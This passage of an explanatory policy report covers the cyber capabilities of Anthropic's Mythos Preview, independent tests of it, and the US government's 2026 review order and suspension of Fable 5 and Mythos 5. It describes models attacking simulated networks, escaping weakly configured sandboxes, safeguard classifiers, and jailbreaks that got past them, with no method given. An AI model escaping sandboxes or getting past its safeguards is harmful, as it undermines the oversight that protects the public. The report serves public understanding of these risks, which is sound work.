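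The total was also less certain than Anthropic's announcement suggested. The announcement stated as fact that the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, but Carlini and colleagues wrote that they could not be sure the flaws were that severe. Security contractors hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the model's reports, agreeing exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and coming within one level in 98%. From these reviews, the team estimated that the model had found more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. But Anthropic had sent the contractors the flaws it considered most severe first, so the 198 reports were probably not typical of the rest.

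There is less reason to doubt that most of the flaws existed. The team concentrated on memory-handling errors, which standard tools can confirm automatically. Anthropic had earlier reported 112 such flaws in Firefox using Opus 4.6, and all of them turned out to be real. By Anthropic's own count, it and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws by May 22, and the company said that checking and patching them had become the bottleneck. The better evidence on the model's abilities came from people who tested it themselves.

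### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

AISI had access to the model before its release to partners and set its own tasks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

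These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack on the network has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to carry it out. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It did not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

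The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no staff or software defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also given it access to the network at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Outside testers whose results Anthropic included in the system card similarly found that the model could escape from sandboxes with known weaknesses, but it found no new way out of one that was up to date and properly configured.

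AISI later tested a newer version of the model and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten, as many as the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested first.

The institute also estimates the longest hacking task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time an expert would need. In February it calculated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded that trend, but AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Only six of its tasks were eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the test had become too easy to find the model's limit.

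### Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June and considered the skill of finding flaws separately from that of building exploits for them.

To measure progress on exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and tracked its rise since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five). Some people had argued that the two models were about equally good, which Epoch AI attributed to flaws in early comparisons. Several used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and some used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. The index is not entirely independent of the developers, since one of the four tests that contributed most to the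 jump, a set of flawed financial programs, was Anthropic's own. The other three, including AISI's simulated networks, came from outside the company.

The evidence on finding flaws was weaker because no good benchmark existed. In *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had publicly recorded. The count exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. In June it reached around 1,500, more than three and a half times the highest month before the announcement. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million worth of usage, and OpenAI had started a similar effort called Daybreak. With so much more searching, an older model might also have produced a large increase.

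Partners' reports were mixed. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers but said it had found no new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but that figure also covered OpenAI's models. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, were the most sceptical. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the AI tools used earlier. Curl is an unusually hard test, though, because experts and those tools had already examined it very thoroughly and may have left little to find.

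Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. It thought the new model's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, which save people a lot of checking. It did not think the model's abilities were just hype. It expected that if they became widely available, companies would have to patch much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks.

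### Attempts with smaller models

If small, freely available models could do the same work, withholding Mythos Preview would keep little from attackers. AISLE, a security startup, gave small models the code around some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, and reported that even some open-weight ones recognised them. Commenters on a forum post, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, objected that Mythos Preview had done the hard part, searching entire programs, while AISLE had picked out the relevant passages in advance. One commenter also noted that the models had flagged the flaw in all 18 trials where it was present, but had raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 where it was not, which limits their usefulness.

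AISLE responded to the first objection with a second experiment. Its paper *System Over Model* describes a program that runs small models over a whole codebase without anyone choosing the passages. The program repeatedly detected one of Anthropic's main examples, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, using models with as few as 3.6 billion active parameters. It also found new flaws in FreeBSD that the maintainers confirmed. The new flaws are stronger evidence than the rediscovery of a known one, because nobody could have steered the models towards them.

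*System Over Model, Tested* describes what happened when someone else later ran AISLE's program on about fifty files of FreeBSD code with two open-weight models. At first both models seemed to miss the flaw. A second run found it, but also produced many false positives. An attacker or defender using such a model would need skilled people or a better model to separate the real flaws from the false ones.

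These experiments show that cheap models can find some serious flaws when they are part of a well-designed system. They do not show that cheap models can find as many flaws as Mythos Preview or turn them into working exploits. Anthropic had not claimed that only Mythos Preview could find flaws. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked but almost never built an exploit without help. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had been most concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. The case for a large marginal risk therefore depends on the model's ability to build exploits, and the independent evidence on that ability mostly supports Anthropic.

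### The charge of marketing

Critics, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to promote its product, as others had accused OpenAI of doing in 2019. Anthropic did stand to gain, because the announcement brought it a great deal of attention and gave some of the world's largest companies access to its newest model, which they would later have to pay for. Anthropic also used the occasion to argue that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, a position that favors its own interests as an American AI company.

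Even sympathetic observers were unsure how much to discount the claims about the model's cyber capabilities. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, made a video about the model a few days after the announcement and faced criticism for being too alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he later put himself at "50/50" on the question.

The test results count against the idea that the announcement was only marketing. AISI does not sell Anthropic's models, and it found a clear improvement over everything it had tested before. Anthropic also published unflattering details, such as the model's failure to build an exploit for a flaw it had found in cloud software. The criticism is more convincing when applied to particular claims. The figure of "thousands" of severe flaws was an estimate, and the announcement described a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws,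 although the evidence for a leap in finding them was much thinner.

Others suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer the model to everyone and was presenting a shortage as caution. Outsiders would find this hard to rule out, and Anthropic's stated reason was "largely" about hacking, which leaves room for other reasons. But a company short of computing power could have raised the price or put customers on a waiting list. A shortage would not explain why Anthropic limited its partners to cybersecurity work, or why it offered them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic kept to its original explanation in May, when Cheng and colleagues again named the model's skill with exploits as a primary reason for the limited release.

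## Washington's response: from bank briefings to a secret review framework

Anthropic was in court against the US government when it announced Mythos Preview. A month earlier the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label officials usually reserve for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. The dispute was about a contract, not hacking, but it meant officials who wanted the new model, or a say in who used it, were dealing with a company the president had tried to expel from government.

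### The supply chain designation

Until early 2026, Anthropic provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The company refused to allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) explained that the Pentagon considered these terms too vague and wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes". Talks broke down, and at the end of February Trump announced on social media that the government would stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the company's designation as a supply-chain risk.

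Anthropic received the formal letter on March 4. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded the next day in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, using the administration's name for the Defense Department. Amodei (2026) argued that the underlying statute exists to protect the government, not to punish a supplier, and that it requires the least restrictive means of doing so. On this reading, military contractors had to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, only in their Pentagon work. Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk*, reported that the designation could force other government contractors to give up Claude.

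Anthropic sued in two federal courts. In March, District Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's instruction that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products. In the week of the Mythos announcement, an appeals court declined to pause the Pentagon's designation. As a result, in mid-April Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts but could work with the rest of the government.

None of this was a reaction to Mythos Preview. The designation came first, and both sides described their quarrel as one about permitted uses.

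### The warning to the banks

The first known official reaction came on April 7, the day of the announcement, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury at short notice. Those called included the chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, whose bank was already one of Anthropic's partners, could not attend. Many of the others were in Washington for an industry meeting.

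Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos Preview and similar models, and to protect their systems. Regulators consider all the invited banks important to the stability of the financial system. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the financial system and was unrelated to the administration's feud with Anthropic.

The link to Mythos Preview is better supported here than at any later step, because a named official confirmed it. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said on Fox News that Bessent and Powell had gone through the cyber risks with the bankers. The officials probably knew about those risks mainly from Anthropic. *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (Claims Journal, 2026) cites a source who told Reuters that the company had briefed senior officials before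 the release. Neither that report nor Bloomberg's mentions a government test of the model before the meeting.

Hassett also spoke of Anthropic "agreeing to hold back the public release of the model" until officials had worked out what to do. Anthropic had presented the decision as its own and made a wider release conditional on better safeguards, not official approval. Hassett may have been describing a private understanding, or claiming some credit for a decision the company had already made.

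### Agencies ask for the model

Within days, some government agencies wanted to use Mythos Preview themselves. They asked the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the president, whether the rules allowed it. The departments of Energy and the Treasury, which help protect the electric grid and the financial system, could use the model to find where companies and local governments were open to attack.

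The officials who spoke anonymously to Axios disagreed about Anthropic's motives. One said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to work with the company. Another accused it of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos Preview to find "friendly ears in the government", and said this was working. The second official still thought the government should evaluate every model to see how far the technology had come.

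David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a frequent critic of Anthropic, took the warning more seriously than earlier ones. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) quoted him as calling the cyber threat "more on the real side". He argued, without relying on Anthropic's test results, that a model that gets better at programming will also get better at finding bugs, including security flaws, and at combining several flaws into one attack. Anthropic's engineers had given much the same explanation, but anyone who knew the field could have reached it independently.

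On April 17, Amodei met Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, at the White House. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive" and that the administration was seeking wider access to the model. By the end of the month, officials were drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the supply chain designation, according to Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon remained hostile. On April 30, Hegseth told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company, although the National Security Agency (NSA), part of his department, was using Mythos Preview by then.

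### The objection to a wider rollout

At about the same time, the White House tried to limit who else could use the model. Roughly fifty organisations had access, and Anthropic wanted to add about seventy more. The Wall Street Journal first reported that the administration opposed this. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gave two reasons, which Bloomberg had attributed to an unnamed official.

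The first reason was security, and The Next Web suggested that the reported unauthorised access in April had made officials more anxious. The second was computing power. Officials feared Anthropic could not serve 120 organisations without slowing the model for the government. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reported that Sacks and others believed the company had less capacity than its competitors and that its new supply deals would take time to help.

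Anthropic denied the second point. "Compute is not a constraint", a spokesperson told Axios, adding that the company was discussing with the government how to bring in more organisations. Outsiders had no figures to settle the dispute, though some critics had suspected a shortage from the start. Anthropic had a commercial reason to deny one, and the officials were protecting their own supply.

If the model is too dangerous for seventy more companies, the government is acting as a safety regulator, but if supply is short, it is acting as a customer that wants to be served first. In either case, officials were clearly reacting to Mythos Preview. By then the NSA had its own experience with the model, so they did not depend entirely on what Anthropic had told them.

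The reports mention no law under which the White House could have stopped the expansion. Anthropic apparently held back anyway, and Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) said the White House had "rejected" the plan. The delay lasted about five weeks, until June 2, when Anthropic added some 150 organisations, twice as many as the White House had opposed in April.

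### The testing agreements of May 5

On May 5, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI that let it test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than forty evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Staff from other agencies could take part, and some tests could happen in classified settings.

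The announcement does not mention Mythos Preview. CAISI attributed the new terms to instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and to the administration's AI Action Plan, and it presented the agreements as an extension of earlier partnerships. The timing suggests that Mythos Preview gave the talks some urgency, but that is an inference. Another hint comes from Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report that around April, Lutnick had invited the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI.

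These agreements were voluntary and gave CAISI no power to delay a release. The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had no provision for informing the public about the tests. Later that month, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company had called for some version of this testing to be required nationally.

### The signing Trump called off

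Bessent, Wiles, Cairncross and Kratsios had meanwhile been working on an executive order that would set up voluntary government testing of the most advanced models and use AI to find weaknesses in public networks. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but called off the ceremony that day, when some of the invited executives were already travelling to Washington.

Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of" the order because it might get in the way of America's lead over China. He did not say which aspects. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had played a key role in lobbying against it. Some sources in Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the signing was postponed because several chief executives could not attend, but the article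 left the question open. The explanations are compatible, but only the first comes from Trump, who made the decision.

The changes to the text suggest what the objections were about. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer gave it to other partners, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. It also adds the commerce secretary to the officials who must be consulted. BGR considered these the two notable differences, so the administration had shortened the review but kept it.

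### What Executive Order 14409 does

Trump signed the order on June 2. Its full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), names no company or model, so the evidence linking it to Mythos Preview comes from its content and from news reports from the time. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) traced the draft to concerns about systems "like Anthropic's unreleased Mythos". The order's procedure also resembles Project Glasswing. The main change is that the government now gets the model before the selected defenders do and helps to choose them.

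The procedure has four steps.

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests for measuring how well models can hack, and a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on passes the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
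3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the third step come before the release to partners, which may itself come weeks or months before a public release. If the order had existed in the spring, the window for Mythos Preview could have opened on March 8, four days after the Pentagon's letter reached Anthropic. The order sets 30 days as the maximum but sets no minimum, and it does not specify what should happen if the government finds something alarming.

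In April, officials had to judge Anthropic's claims largely from the company's own briefings. The order gives the decision to the NSA director, whose agency has experience hacking foreign systems and makes its own measurement. But the agency can do so only if the developer comes forward, and the public has no way to check the result.

The order defines danger more narrowly than Biden's did in 2023.

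| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers that count | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, escape from human control, other serious risks | Hacking |
| Threshold | Published, and based at first on computing power | Classified, and based on tests |
| What developers must do | Report training plans, security and test results | Nothing |
| Early government access | Not required | Voluntary, up to 30 days |

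A model that could help someone make a virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside the new order, however dangerous it was.

The rest of the order deals mostly with defence. It gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. Companies can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep different teams from searching the same code, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which repairs come first. Anthropic had reported in May that checking and patching were the bottleneck, but the order provides no new money for the work. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had made no specific request to fund the clearinghouse in 2027.

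CISA was also to help state governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This would extend early access well beyond the large technology companies that dominated Anthropic's first list. In a separate memorandum three days later, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

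The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. But this limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

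### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, which sets the detailed rules for steps two to four. On August 3, a White House official said the framework had been ready on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that the official claimed to be talking to "many more" companies. The next day, White House staff presented the finished version to industry representatives.

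Three people familiar with the discussions then told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Going by the order, the framework should cover how the government protects a developer's secrets while it has the model, and how the government and the developer choose trusted partners. Outsiders could not tell whether a foreign government might qualify as a trusted partner.

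They also could not tell how the framework treats open-weight models. Sources told Axios that the meetings had covered open-source models, without elaborating, and that Nvidia staff had taken part. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a prominent advocate of open models and had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. The order's procedure is poorly suited to such models. A company that plans to publish its weights can go through the early steps, but the review is of little use if the government or a partner finds a problem only after publication. Chinese developers, who make many of the strongest open-weight models, also have little reason to seek the NSA's opinion.

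Smaller developers had a more immediate complaint about the framework's secrecy. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview and that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the text published. A large company that has read the rules can set aside time for the review, prepare the access the government will want and ask early whether its model is likely to be covered. A start-up that has not read them may learn about the review only when its model is nearly finished, with investors and customers waiting. It is unclear how much this has hurt small developers, since those whose models are far below the threshold lose nothing.

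The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, discussed it in the legal publication Lawfare. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) listed several unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

By then the administration had reorganised the surrounding institutions. On September 29, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and technology companies signed a separate accord. CAISI's new name uses the term. Trump then chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which was to consult AI companies, infrastructure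 operators, consumers and religious organisations (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The rules for testing were still private on October 12, when Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, bringing control over testing closer to the president.

### Whether the framework is licensing in practice

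A licensing system normally has a duty to apply, an official who can refuse, and a penalty for going ahead without permission. The June 2 order contains none of these, but critics argue that the government has created all three in practice.

Conner made the argument at length in an article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The argument depends on events outside the order. On June 12 the government cut off access to Anthropic's models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for official agreement before a broad launch. Conner argued that no company that has watched this happen will feel free to decline a "voluntary" review, and that the government now in effect decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it, all without a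 law from Congress.

The argument also has support on the right. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and treated the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 episodes as confirmation of a prediction its author had made when Trump signed the order. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, was more restrained, calling the order "voluntary in form" while pointing to the substantial machinery it sets up.

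The administration's answer begins with the signed text, which explicitly rules out a licensing requirement. Trump had rejected the May draft because it might slow American companies down. In September, the vice president was still describing the administration's approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. A voluntary scheme also has practical advantages. Officials can set it up in two months without waiting for Congress, and they can change the tests as models improve. Companies had reasons to take part too, since the NSA may find problems they missed, and officials who are already familiar with a model are less likely to be alarmed by it later.

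The critics are right that pressure can make a voluntary system compulsory, but their two main examples don't show this happening under the framework, because both date from June and officials did not finish the framework until August. The order against Anthropic relied on export law and concerned models that were already in use. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the government was punishing the company for refusing a review. The order did show that the government could take a model off the market within hours, and every developer that later received a request knew this. GPT-5.6 is the better example for the critics, because OpenAI wanted an open launch and gave it up when officials asked.

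A different criticism is that the system is too weak. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a voluntary review leaves gaps if a major developer doesn't take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems attractive to hackers. Both criticisms can be true, because a company that depends on government contracts or goodwill may feel it has no choice but to take part, while a developer abroad, or one willing to risk the consequences, can ignore the review.

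A formal licence would also give companies some protection they now lack. Licensing laws usually set out criteria and deadlines, and an applicant can challenge a refusal in court. Under its own terms, Executive Order 14409 creates no enforceable rights against the government. If officials asked for a delay, a company could comply or risk their displeasure by refusing, but it could not use the order to make them justify the request. Conner worries that a president could exploit this to favour some companies or to demand changes in what a model says about politics. These examples were hypothetical, but Conner argued that the administration's treatment of Anthropic made them easier to believe.

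The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. Publishing the tests would show foreign governments which hacking abilities the NSA considers dangerous, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. These reasons do not apply to the rules on confidentiality agreements or to how officials select partners. The order does not classify the framework or require anyone to publish it. Asked about this, the White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which describes the policy without giving a reason for it.

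Conner did not object to the government having some power over dangerous models, and accepted that another administration might have acted against Anthropic's models too. Conner proposed that Congress grant a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Several senators had already written to the administration to ask what the framework contained.

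## The US government suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews, Anthropic released two versions of a model about as capable as Mythos Preview. Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with the hacking safeguards lifted, and only Project Glasswing partners could use it. Both cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

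Three days later, the US government issued an order that took both models offline. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the administration had never ordered an AI company to restrict access to one of its models.

### The launch and its safeguards

In April Anthropic had said it would release the model more widely only once it had certain safeguards, and in June it judged that it had them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company had gone from a handful of users to a public version in less than three months. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

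The most important safeguards were classifiers that detected requests involving three subjects: hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier detected such a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead of Fable 5, and the user was told. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's tests of hacking skill, although nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those tests.

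Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. It broadened its biology safeguards because Mythos-class models had outperformed specialised programs at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful in gene therapy but could also be misused. Anthropic therefore sent most questions on biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, and planned to give selected researchers a version without that restriction.

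Anthropic made the classifiers oversensitive so that they would miss fewer dangerous requests, though this meant they would also catch some harmless ones. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The company also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to help detect attacks spread over many requests.

Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding weaknesses, without producing a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief period of testing. The company thought nobody could completely rule out universal jailbreaks, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect an attacker before much harm was done. At launch, Anthropic claimed that Fable 5 was safe enough to sell, while openly expecting some people to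 get past the safeguards.

It is unclear how far the government had agreed to the launch. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told officials the date several times and they did not object. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic went further and said the government had explicitly approved the release. Neither article quotes an official confirming this.

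### Amodei asks for a power to block models

The day after the launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to stop releases like this one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared advanced models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He proposed a regulator based on the Federal Aviation Administration. Models would have to pass technical tests, and the authorities could have a release "blocked or reversed" if the model failed.

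Under the proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing-power threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model based on that assessment, but only over one of those four risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Amodei cited Mythos Preview as perhaps the clearest sign that the dangers had arrived, and welcomed Trump's June 2 order as a small step in the right direction. In an interview on June 11, he again asked for a power to block unsafe technology "in a narrow way" (Leath 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*).

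### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

That same week, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way to prompt it past a safeguard. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstructed what followed from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call arranged for another purpose. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that the hacking abilities of other companies' models were also a concern.

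Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to want the model shut down. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials to raise the alarm on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but it did not name the companies or describe what they said.

The next day, Friday, June 12, went as follows, in Eastern time:

- Early in the day, according to an official, the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.
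- At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models because of a threat to national security. The source said it gave no further details.
- At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. It required a licence before the company could give any foreign national access to either model, in the United States or abroad.
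- By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the government treats giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology as a deemed export, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The ban also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company complied by shutting the models off for everyone, as officials had asked at 1 p.m. Less powerful Claude models stayed online.

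### The administration's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, by then co-chairman of the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a June 13 post on X. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) presented the post alongside Anthropic's reply. The table also includes claims that unnamed people on each side made to Axios.

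| Disputed point | Sacks and other officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| The launch | Anthropic knew that a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway | The government knew of the launch and had approved it |
| The flaw | A way past the barrier around a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition | The bypass was narrow, and other public models could do the same things |
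| Friday's talks | Amodei refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| The reason for the order | Officials acted reluctantly, and earlier disputes played no part | The order was a misunderstanding |

The post set out what Sacks believed to be true, based on conversations with people inside and outside government. Sacks did not claim to have been in the talks. Other reports support part of the post. Fortune (2026) relayed a Politico story, which reported that senior officials called the order a last resort and that Bessent told Amodei during a call that he was making a bad decision.

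There is fairly strong evidence that Amodei declined to withdraw Fable 5. Officials said so repeatedly, and Anthropic publicly argued that a recall was unjustified. It is less clear whether the company also refused to fix the flaw. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic first responded that the flaw was "not a real issue", but the source close to the company disputed that account. The two demands may have differed little in practice that Friday. Anthropic announced a fix 18 days later, after training a new classifier, so it probably could not have produced one in 90 minutes.

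Some people suspected that the real motive was the quarrel over the Pentagon's contract. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly worked for the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, but called it "cartoonish" either way (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*). Sacks denied that the order was connected to the quarrel.

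There is better evidence for another motive, concern about who already had the more dangerous version. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, to receive Mythos Preview. Anthropic then added about fifty more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan took these details from The Washington Post, which also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked.

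*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) likewise reported that officials had acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. Both accounts could be true, since officials may not have shared this reason with the company.

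### What officials put their names to

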